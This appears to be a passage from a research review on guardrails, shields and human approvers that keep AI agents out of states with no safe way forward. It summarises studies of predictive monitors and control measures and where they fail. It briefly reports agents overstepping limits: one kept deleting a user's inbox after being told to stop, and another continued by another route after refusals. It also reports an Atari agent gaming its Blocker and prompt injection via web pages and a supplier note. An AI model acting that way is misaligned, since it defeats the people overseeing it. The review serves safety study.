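Reversibility seems to offer a simpler test, since an agent that can always go back should never be trapped. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) train a classifier to estimate reversibility from the agent's experience. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the classifier predicts whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. If a vase often goes from whole to broken but never from broken to whole, breaking it is probably irreversible. The method needs no human labels, because the records already show which state came first.

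*When to Ask for Help* also trains a classifier to estimate whether the agent's current state is irreversible. This estimate can show when an agent needs help, but a shield has to identify an irreversible state before the agent enters it.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method of Grinsztajn and colleagues for comparing states only within a short, fixed time window, which can miss longer paths back, and for using a single threshold in every situation. Its alternative keeps a running estimate of reversibility over an adjustable number of steps and adds an explicit rollback operation. Researchers were still working on how to measure reversibility in September 2026, when *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) proposed a benchmark for agents that learn without resets.

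Even a perfect estimate of reversibility would not identify the steps that doom a history. Suppose the agent has two irreplaceable keys, either of which can renew the backup. Destroying one is irreversible but harmless, because the agent can still renew the backup with the other. A shield that blocked every irreversible step would block this one unnecessarily.

A reversible step can also doom the history if the environment changes before the agent reverses it. Suppose the agent has one key, and an administrator will replace it one step after the agent asks. With the backup's countdown at 2, the agent revokes the key and the countdown falls to 1. The agent asks for a new key at the next step and gets one, but by then the countdown has reached 0 and the backup has expired. If the countdown had started at 3, the agent would have had one more step and could have renewed the backup in time.

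The mistake comes from looking only at the key, because getting it back does not restore the earlier countdown and so does not return the agent to its earlier state. Reversibility guarantees safety if the agent started in W, is certain to restore everything that matters for safety, and passes only through safe states on the way back. Undoing the step is then the first part of a recovery plan. An estimate of which changes are more likely does not give that certainty, because it describes what usually happens.

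### Learning to recognise dead ends

Another approach, *Recovery RL* (2020), first uses existing data to learn which states are likely to lead to violations. It then trains one policy to do the task and another to take over when a violation seems likely and guide the agent back to safety. This resembles Simplex, but it relies on a learned estimate of risk instead of a proof that recovery will work.

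The researchers compared the method with five earlier ones in six simulated environments and in an obstacle-avoidance task on a real robot. By their measure, it traded off task completion against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently in simulation and 3 times more efficiently on the robot. The estimate was useful in these tests, but it can still miss a dooming step or block a safe one, so it provides neither an inner nor an outer bound on W.

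In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) look for dead ends, states in which an intensive-care patient will die whatever treatment follows. These states are doomed in the stronger sense, that failure is certain. This sense suits intensive care better than the weaker one, that success can't be guaranteed, because doctors can rarely guarantee survival and almost every seriously ill patient would count as doomed. Their rule is that the more likely a treatment is to lead to a dead end, the more often a policy should avoid it.

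The researchers trained three neural networks, one to build a description of the patient's state and two to find and confirm dead ends. In the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the networks identified apparent dead ends. The researchers also found differences between the treatments that the method classified as secure and those that doctors gave. But the records show only what followed the treatments patients received, so they can't prove that no other treatment would have saved a patient.

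## Do predictive guardrails give language-model agents this foresight?

The shorter tests still need a model of what the next steps may lead to, and nobody has a complete one for an agent that uses a browser, a command line or an email account. Such agents are usually built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which reads a text description of the situation and acts by writing commands. Researchers have proposed predictive guardrails that forecast the consequences of a proposed action before the agent carries it out.

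*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that gets a software project running by changing the version of Python in the computer's base installation. Other programs that relied on the old version then break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. A check for immediate harm would miss this because the change looks like a routine upgrade.

### Why nobody can compute the winning region

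A language-model agent usually comes without any of the inputs that the algorithm for W needs: a finite set of states, a model of what may follow each action, and a rule that separates safe states from unsafe ones.

The state of a computer includes the contents of its files. A one-kilobyte file can have about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different contents, whereas current methods for computing W handle billions of states. The designer of a drone's shield can leave temperature out of the state, but on a computer almost any detail may matter, since even one line in a settings file can determine whether a restart is harmless.

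A model of the environment would have to cover websites, other programs, and the people who receive the agent's emails. A designer could assume that these might do anything, but then W would be empty or nearly empty. For example, any recipient might forward any message, so a shield that had to rule out embarrassing leaks would block every email.

The safety property is often missing too. Whether a message reveals confidential information depends on what the text means and who may read it. Companies write such rules in ordinary language, and an automaton can't check them.

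### Two kinds of forecast

Without W, a guardrail can estimate how likely harm is if the agent carries on as usual, or whether any course of action would still avoid harm. Only the second estimate addresses the winning-region question.

Let π be the agent's usual behaviour, and let risk_π(s) be the probability of eventual harm from state s if the agent keeps following π. The lowest attainable risk β(s) can't be higher than this, since π is one of the policies available:

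β(s) ≤ risk_π(s)

A correct forecast of no risk under π shows that the state is in W, because the agent's usual behaviour is then a working recovery plan, but a forecast of high risk doesn't show that the state is outside W. For example, an agent might still have the key to its backup when the countdown is at 1, but renew only half the time at this point. The backup then has a 50% chance of expiring at the next step, even though the agent could keep it safe by renewing.

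A forecast over a limited number of steps can err in the other direction because, like a short lookahead, it misses any harm beyond those steps.

### A Markov chain of the agent's habits

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, estimates risk from records of the agent's earlier runs. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state. The program counts how often one state followed another in the records and turns the counts into probabilities. It also gives a small probability to possible transitions that the records don't contain.

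The result is a Markov chain, a model that contains the probability of moving from each state to any other but no choice of actions. At every step, the monitor computes the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state from the current one. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions and lets it choose again.

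Because the chain has no actions, it can only estimate what will probably happen. It combines the agent's habits with the behaviour of the environment, so it can't distinguish a robot that could still turn off the stove but usually forgets from one that can no longer turn it off.

The researchers tested the monitor on household tasks in a simulator, with an agent based on the language model GPT-4o-mini.

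| Response to low predicted safety | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent early prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warnings preserved about 80% of the original task completion and cut unsafe runs by about two thirds. They helped because the agent often still had a safe option and took it when told of the danger.

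The monitor was also tested on a driving program that does not use a language model, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. With θ = 0.3, it raised no alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, three of the seven less than a second before. The longest warning in the study, 38.66 seconds, required θ = 0.7, at which the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

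These times count back from the violation, not from the last moment at which the car could have avoided it. The car in the cliff example travels at 20 metres per second and may need 50 metres to stop, so it has to start braking at least 2.5 seconds before it would reach the edge. A correct warning one second ahead would come too late to prevent the fall.

The researchers built each chain from 30 recorded runs. They calculated that estimating the true probability to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks. For driving, a weaker guarantee takes between 185 and 1,016 runs. The test results are therefore evidence that the monitor was useful in these scenarios, but its probabilities carry no guarantee. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would depend on the chosen facts recording everything about the past that affects the future.

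### A language model as the environment model

SafePred, a guardrail by Chen and colleagues, uses a language model to predict in words the consequences of an agent's actions on a computer. Before the agent acts, SafePred gives the model a description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the last few steps, the current plan and a list of safety policies. The model predicts what will change on the screen and how the action may affect the rest of the task. It then lists the policies that the action would violate, and SafePred converts this list into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and must propose another action. It may also have to revise its plan.

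SafePred makes its long-term forecast directly from the current screen. It doesn't simulate a chain of future screens, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable when web pages change or an attacker interferes. The predictor's instructions are to consider whether the action could cause irreversible changes, create obstacles or commit the agent to a path that is hard to undo. These are useful warning signs, but an irreversible step can be harmless, as the two-key example in the previous section shows. The instructions don't include finding a safe course of action from the resulting state, so SafePred forecasts probable harm without testing whether a safe continuation exists.

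The tests used an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with Qwen3-Max as the predictor. OS-Harm is a set of desktop computer tasks, some of which tempt the agent to do something harmful. In WASP, attackers hide instructions in web pages.

| Benchmark | Followed the policies, without and with SafePred | Completed the task, without and with SafePred |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | 87.0% and 99.0% | 22.0% and 35.0% |
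| WASP | 54.8% and 97.6% | 63.1% and 97.6% |

SafePred improved both measures, so it didn't achieve its safety gains merely by stopping the agent. On OS-Harm, the agent used almost twice as many tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) with SafePred as without a guardrail, and each task took about three times as long.

There is much less evidence about delayed harm. Chen and colleagues selected 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. Compliance on these tasks rose from 93.2% to 100%, a difference of three tasks. A general instruction to be safe also raised compliance to 100%, but the agent then completed only 2.3% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations and don't represent delayed or cumulative harm well. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from steps that were already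 dangerous when the agent proposed them.

### A cheaper forecast

A language model that reads the whole history before every step is slow. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written forecast with a small neural network that summarizes the run as a fixed-size list of numbers. After each proposed action, the network predicts the next step's summary and calculates two scores from it, one for immediate danger and one for danger that is building up. DreamGuard blocks the action if the immediate danger score is high and puts it on hold if the combined score is high.

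The network learns from recorded runs in which people and a language model marked the first hazardous step. For the score of growing danger, a step that comes d steps before the hazard has the training target

exp(−(d − 1)/ρ) if d ≤ K, and 0 otherwise

The target is 1 at the step just before the hazard and falls with distance. The number ρ controls how quickly it falls, and K is the farthest distance that counts.

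This target measures closeness to harm, not whether the agent could still avoid it. Suppose K is 10 and an agent revokes its key when the countdown is at 30. The backup expires 29 steps later, so the revocation has a target of 0. The last ten steps of waiting have high targets, although the agent can no longer change anything. Another agent that keeps its key but lets the countdown run out has the same high targets on its last steps, even though it could have renewed the backup at any of them. DreamGuard therefore estimates what will probably happen, based on what happened in similar runs.

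Lin and colleagues trained the network on SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk builds up over several steps. On held-out runs from the same collection, it flagged 96.3% of the unsafe runs and 3.7% of the safe ones. It also intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe runs, an average of 3.63 steps ahead. On three other benchmarks, where most hazards are immediate, it flagged between 74% and 77% of unsafe runs and between 10% and 29% of safe ones. Each check took about 25 milliseconds.

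In the same comparison, SafePred took more than 7 seconds per check. On SafetyDrift, it flagged only 37.0% of the unsafe runs but 44.4% of the safe ones. The comparison favours DreamGuard because it was trained on SafetyDrift data, but the results show that SafePred's high scores on its own benchmarks may not carry over to risks that build slowly.

In a live test with an agent based on GPT-5.1, DreamGuard achieved a safety rate of 72.9% and preserved 90.4% of task utility. The lead of 3.63 steps, like that of the driving warnings, is measured back from the hazard. The annotations don't mark the last step from which a safe course was still available, so some of these early interventions may have come too late to help.

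*JANUS* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a guardrail on simulated runs. Several language-model programs generate tasks, tools and attacks, simulate an agent's actions, and filter the results. The guardrail learns to recognise current risks and to predict later unsafe outcomes from the first part of a run. Because it learns from how simulated runs continue, it too forecasts probable harm.

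### Guardrails defined by whether a safe course remains

The definitions in *SafeMCP* come closer to the winning region. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed it for agents that obtain tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside programs and data. Their unsafe set U contains every catastrophic failure state and every state in which all available actions are certain to lead into U. The guardrail should withhold any tool whose use could lead into U. In one example, it withholds a tool for switching off the firewall, and the agent completes its task by configuring specific ports instead.

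The set U contains only states from which failure is certain, which is the stronger sense of "doomed". Wang and colleagues claim that every state outside U has an action with no chance of leading into U. This is true if every action has a single certain result, but it can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose that renewing the backup fails 1% of the time and the countdown is at 1. The state is outside U because renewing usually works, but every action has some chance of leading into U, so the guardrail would have to withhold them all.

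The guardrail uses a language model to predict the next state, label it safe, critical or unsafe, and list the tools that could cause irreversible harm from there. It doesn't compute U. The model's training included 2,000 worked examples, split equally among the three labels. Wang and colleagues report that the guardrail reduced risk and preserved usefulness on three benchmarks. Those results concern the learned labels, which may differ from the formal set.

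Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train a guardrail to estimate directly whether a safe course remains. They define a margin ℓ(s), the distance of state s from failure. For a shopping agent that has to leave its user enough money to live on, ℓ is the bank balance minus the monthly cost of living. The value of a situation z is

V(z) = the highest, over all policies, of the lowest margin ℓ that ever occurs

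If V is at least zero, some policy keeps the agent out of failure forever. The variable z summarizes what the agent has observed and done, since the agent may not know the true state.

The guardrail uses reinforcement learning in a simulator to learn an estimate of V and a fallback policy that tries to keep the margin as large as possible. It allows an action if the estimated margin afterwards is positive and otherwise carries out the fallback action. Pandya and colleagues argue that most guardrails lack a fallback policy and can only refuse, which is dangerous when a car is heading for an obstacle.

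In tests on simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the guardrail detected unsafe behaviour more accurately than guardrails trained on text labels or one-step outcomes, without reducing task performance. The same guardrail could protect several language-model agents.

This is the winning-region question, but the answer is a learned estimate. When outcomes are uncertain, the formula for V averages over possible next states. An action with a 90% chance of leaving a margin of 200 dollars and a 10% chance of a 500-dollar shortfall has an average margin of 130 dollars, so it can pass despite the risk. The method also requires a simulator and a numerical measure of failure, which are available for driving and bank balances but not for most office work.

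### Advice and gates

The designers of predictive guardrails mostly test the complete system. A lower violation rate in such a test doesn't show whether the forecasts were right or whether the agent used them. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the forecasts and the agent's use of them separately.

The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent acted without forecasts. In the second, it could ask a predictor for advice and was free to ignore it. In the third, a gate checked proposed actions, blocked those with a high predicted risk and asked the agent for alternatives. The predictor's instructions followed SafePred's approach. Four language models acted as agents, and each also served as its own predictor. The researchers tested them on HarnessAudit, a set of office workflows with rules about tools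 and information, and IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks.

The table gives the HarnessAudit scores (out of 100) without forecasts, with advice and with a gate. Safety adherence measures how well the agent followed the rules.

| Agent | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 73.4, 85.1 | 83.6, 84.4, 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 70.1, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2, 88.2 |
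| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 62.5, 74.5 | 85.7, 84.2, 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 75.1, 78.3 | 89.8, 83.3, 85.2 |

The gate improved safety for all four agents, although two of them completed noticeably less of their work. Advice improved safety for two agents and reduced it for the other two. Qwen3.5-27B also became less safe with advice from two other predictors, so its result probably isn't specific to one predictor.

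Averaged over the four agents, the gate raised token use per office task from about 135,000 to 850,000, a 6.3-fold increase. For household tasks, token use rose 3.2-fold.

In the household tasks, the gate raised the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash, but the share fell for the other three agents. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because GPT-5.6-Terra's share fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when advice was available, even though it never asked for advice in this environment.

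Agents also made poor use of advice. In the office workflows, they asked for it in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action about nine times in ten after receiving it, but the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action to a safe one was 0% to 20%. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found a similar pattern outside safety. Agents were reluctant to use a simulator even when it would have helped, and more capable models were more reluctant. When agents did use it, they often considered only one future or overrode the result.

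Agents sometimes relied on a reassuring forecast instead of checking further. In one workflow, an agent drafted a compliance report and asked whether filing it was safe. The predictor found no violation, and the agent filed the report unchanged. The benchmark's evaluator then recorded a breach of an access rule.

### Forecasts further ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts themselves by giving seven predictors the first part of recorded runs. The task was to predict whether a particular action would be risky, either the current action or one up to five actions later (two for household tasks).

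Overall accuracy was often high, but accuracy can be misleading when most actions are harmless. If 10 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 90% accurate and misses every risk. Recall, the share of risky actions that the predictor flags, is more informative. For several predictors, recall fell sharply for actions after the current one, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate environments, kept a comparatively steady recall when it classified later actions directly.

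This test is harder than predicting the environment, because the predictor also has to guess what the agent will do next. The test measures only whether a later action in one recorded run was risky, not whether the agent had a safe alternative. A predictor could do well and still miss doomed prefixes that happened to end without harm, or treat avoidable harm as inevitable. But the fall in recall shows that forecasts are weakest several steps before the harm, where the winning region would be most useful.

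### Safety from wrong forecasts

Zhao and colleagues next altered the forecasts while keeping the gate in place. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B in the office workflows.

| Forecast given to the agent and gate | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk verdict reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Action tried in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

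Reversing the verdicts gave the highest safety score and the lowest completion score, probably because most proposed actions are harmless. Reversal turns a correct forecast of no risk into a warning, and the gate blocks the action, so the agent does very little and breaks few rules. With reversed forecasts, Gemini-3.7-Flash scored a perfect 100 on safety but only 4.7 on completion.

A safety score means little without a task completion rate. In ProbGuard's strictest setting, 2.6% of runs were unsafe but completion was only 10.4%, so much of the safety may come from stopping the agent. SafePred's results are stronger evidence because completion rose along with compliance, though the agent was an older model. DreamGuard's live test also reports both safety and completion.

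The result with unrelated text is weaker evidence that forecasts don't matter, because the researchers replaced only the explanation and kept the risk verdict, so the gate could still block the same actions. For Qwen3.5-27B, losing the explanation mainly reduced task completion. Gemini-3.7-Flash became less safe and less productive, which suggests that it had been using the explanations.

### Correct about one step

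In the last row of the table, the program tries the proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, instead of forecasting the result. It then checks what happened against the available safety rules. This raised Gemini-3.7-Flash's safety score from 72.2 with normal forecasts to 82.4, but it did not help Qwen3.5-27B. Both agents still committed violations later in their runs.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the agents' later decisions did not preserve the safety that the sandbox had verified. Another explanation is that the sandbox may have let dooming steps through. Trying one action shows only whether the next state is safe, so a sandbox gate resembles the weak shield that uses the safe states F instead of W. The safety checks may also have missed some violations. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

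In one household task, the guardrail detected the danger at the start but had no check on whether the recovery it recommended was possible. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow that strip to be switched off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor's output still listed the strip as live but gave the action a risk of 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

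## Can a human approver tell that a step leaves no safe way forward?

In the power-strip task, the agent relied on a way out that did not exist. An approver can guard against this by applying the winning-region test to each proposed step and asking, "After this step, could I still order a course of action that avoids harm whatever the environment does?"

An approver can confirm that a step leaves a safe way forward by finding one safe course. Showing that none exists is harder, because she has to rule out every course. If she refuses a step because she found no safe course, she may therefore block a harmless one, as a shield with the recovery-plan test does.

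To tell whether a step leaves a safe way forward, the approver has to know the true current state. A prompt such as "Revoke unused key" doesn't show how long the backup has left or whether a second key exists. If she can't find out, she needs a single course of action that works in every state consistent with what she knows.

She also has to know what the environment can do, such as whether anyone reissues lost keys and how fast the countdown may fall. A person's mental model of the environment leaves things out. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) studied this in people who had to find a route around obstacles. Shield designers also simplify, but they do it once and can check the result, whereas an approver may do it again at each prompt.

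Finally, she needs power over the later steps.

### Refusing a step and ordering one

The definition of the winning region W implies that an approver needs power over later steps, but this is an inference, not a published result about approvers.

Being in the winning region W guarantees safety only if the later steps follow a safe strategy. A shield ensures this by continuing to restrict the agent's actions. A human approver can rely on a safe strategy being followed only if she will see every later step and can order the safe one.

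Many approvers can only accept or refuse what the agent proposes. In the key-and-backup example, refusing is not safe because it has the same effect as waiting, and the countdown continues. Suppose the countdown is at 3, the agent has the key, and at every step it proposes to revoke the key. If the approver refuses three times, the backup expires even though she blocked every harmful proposal.

An approver with only a veto doesn't choose the proposals, so they count as moves of the environment. If p is the agent's proposal, the rule for finding her winning region becomes

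Wᵢ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wᵢ : for every proposal p, Post(s, p) ⊆ Wᵢ or Post(s, refuse) ⊆ Wᵢ}

If the agent never proposes renewal, the algorithm removes the states with countdown 1 in the first round, those with countdown 2 in the second and those with countdown 3 in the third, with or without the key. The winning region is then empty. If the approver can order renewal, the region is again the three states with the key. The table adds two more cases.

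| What the approver can do | States from which she can guarantee safety |
|---|---|
| Veto only; the agent never proposes renewal | None |
| Veto only; the agent proposes renewal after every refusal | Key, countdown 2 or 3 |
| Order renewal at any time | Key, countdown 1, 2 or 3 |
| Veto only; refusals also stop the countdown | All six safe states |

The second row excludes countdown 1 because refusing uses up the last step. In the last row, she can keep the backup safe even without the key, but only by refusing everything from then on.

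If the agent might never propose anything better than doing nothing, a veto guarantees safety only in states where refusing every proposal is safe. This is true of much office work, since an unsent email usually harms nobody. But refusing everything is unsafe when a car is moving or a database is halfway through a move to a new server.

Whether an approval is safe also depends on whether the approver will be asked about later steps. With the key and a countdown of 2, she can safely approve waiting if she will get another prompt at 1 and can order renewal then. If the permission settings make the agent ask before revoking keys but not before waiting, that prompt never comes, and the same approval is dooming.

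Existing controls differ in how much power they give the approver to choose what the agent does. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists plan previews, confirmation of single steps, and the ability to interrupt, pause or take over. Confirmation alone only lets the approver block a step, and pausing the agent helps only if the situation doesn't get worse in the meantime. Taking over lets the approver choose the next action, provided they know what to do and have time to do it.

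Even a refusal may not achieve much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several requests, only for the agent to continue by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recalls a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. If an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange notification rather than control.

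### Blocking by hand in Atari games

An early experiment gave human overseers nearly the same job as a shield. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched every frame while a learning agent played an Atari game, slowed down so the person could keep up. The person blocked any action that would cause a "catastrophe", and the agent received a penalty for proposing it. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

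Each game had one designated kind of catastrophe. In *Pong*, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In *Space Invaders*, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in *Road Runner*, it must not die on the first level. The agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, and the agent still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, oversight reduced the death rate 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

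An earlier Blocker for *Road Runner* had failed badly. The agent can earn more points in this game by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

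In two of the games, the overseer could also do more than veto. In *Pong*, the system replaced each blocked move with "up", and in *Space Invaders* it carried out the agent's action without the shot. In *Road Runner*, the agent had to choose again until the Blocker accepted an action. Deaths continued only in *Road Runner*, but its catastrophes were also more varied, so the result doesn't show that deaths continued because the overseer could only veto.

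Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour as

time = seconds per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For *Pong* this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, a little over four hours. The time was this short because the agent attempted catastrophes often. An agent that had already learned to avoid them would attempt one about every 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms to explore, the estimate was at least a year.

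Saunders and colleagues deliberately used only catastrophes that the agent could avoid by changing course just beforehand, so the experiment didn't test the overseer's foresight or require skill at the game. They contrast these catastrophes with losing a point in *Pong*, where the critical error may come hundreds of frames before the loss. A doomed prefix lasts long enough to matter only in cases like *Pong*.

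Later work kept a human supervisor but changed the role. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a supervisor who can order actions by overriding the agent's with her own. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), robot-learning methods since then have let the supervisor decide when to take over, or have called for help when a situation looked new or risky. Most still require a person to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives those tasks to a second learning agent and keeps human takeover as a last resort.

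### What approvers let through

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 13.6% of cases, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers might have taken more care if they had been working on their own projects.

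The drop during a session fits approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Some people stop looking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking. An approver who does this no longer reviews later steps, though her earlier approvals may have depended on her doing so.

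Fatigue can't explain every bad approval. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them. Participants who judged every action allowed 40.3% of the unnecessary ones, although the prompts described each action in plain language. These participants averaged about eight seconds per action.

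The rate varied widely with the action. Of these participants, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some probably allowed the extra call because they found it helpful. Yan's study measures whether people keep an agent to its assigned task, not whether they foresee harm.

Setting rules in advance did not help. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. After adjustment, the share of unnecessary actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who judged every action.

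### Showing the whole plan

An approver might foresee more of a step's consequences if the agent showed its whole plan first. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign of closer scrutiny, but the figures don't show whether users reject the right plans.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as paying by credit card and booking a trip. Depending on their group, participants could edit the agent's plan, intervene while the agent carried it out, do both, or do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws.

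Participants often trusted flawed plans that looked plausible. Their trust matched the plan's quality poorly for flawed plans (group averages of 0.03 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1) and well for good ones (0.75 to 0.97). Editing improved the worst plan slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.4 out of 5, and raised the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. It also lowered the good plans' scores from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

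Intervening during execution raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23% in one task, where the plan was good but the agent tended to pick the wrong itinerary. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues more generally that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one action.

A plan of this kind also differs from the winning-region test. It lists what the agent intends to do if things go as expected, but the approver needs to know what she could order if they don't.

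### Showing the effects

Prompts often show a command but not what it will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of the 290 reports involved uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much improved prompts help. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

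Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

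Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further. The adjusted improvement over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Stating the effect made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where participants approved 7 of 30 with either interface. Careful review of a hundred steps, at 33 seconds each, would take 55 minutes.

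These approvers had to look back at earlier steps. In the invoice example, the harm happens when the agent sends the file, and the approver can still prevent it by refusing, so copying the rows did not doom the history. To recognize a doomed prefix, the approver has to look ahead from a step that is still harmless and see that no later refusal or order will prevent the harm.

### Showing a way back

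A prompt could also show a recovery plan, so that the approver would have to check only one course of action. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) laid some of the groundwork by sorting the actions of 536 agent tools into five levels of reversibility. They tested recoveries for files, databases and web browsers, and found that success depended on what the system had saved beforehand and what had changed since. A label such as "reversible" is therefore reliable only if it states those conditions.

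Their experiments tested the recoveries, not the approvers. None of the studies described here compares people who see a recovery plan with people who don't. The results on agents' plans are a reason for caution, because a plausible recovery plan could reassure an approver even if it would fail.

### Attention and foresight

An approver may, through inattention, miss a danger that is plain in the prompt, or she may read everything carefully and still not foresee that the step will leave no safe course. Showing her fewer prompts may restore her attention, but it won't help if she misunderstands the environment.

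Anthropic's test measured attention, since the command was clearly dangerous and the testers missed more as the session went on. Hossain and colleagues mainly measured whether people had the relevant facts and could connect them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users are supposed to foresee the consequences of an agent's steps while pursuing their own goals and checking the agent's accuracy.

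The closest evidence on foresight comes from programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people tasks in which a coding agent sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect that passed the supplied checks. To find the defect, participants had to imagine a case that nobody had shown them. They resolved 28 of 71 defects. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

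Inattention was only part of the problem, because many participants did check the code. However, they used generic tests that could not expose the defect, and some misread the evidence when they had it. Skill seemed to matter, as the success rate was 17% among the six beginners and 57% among the seven advanced programmers, though both groups were small.

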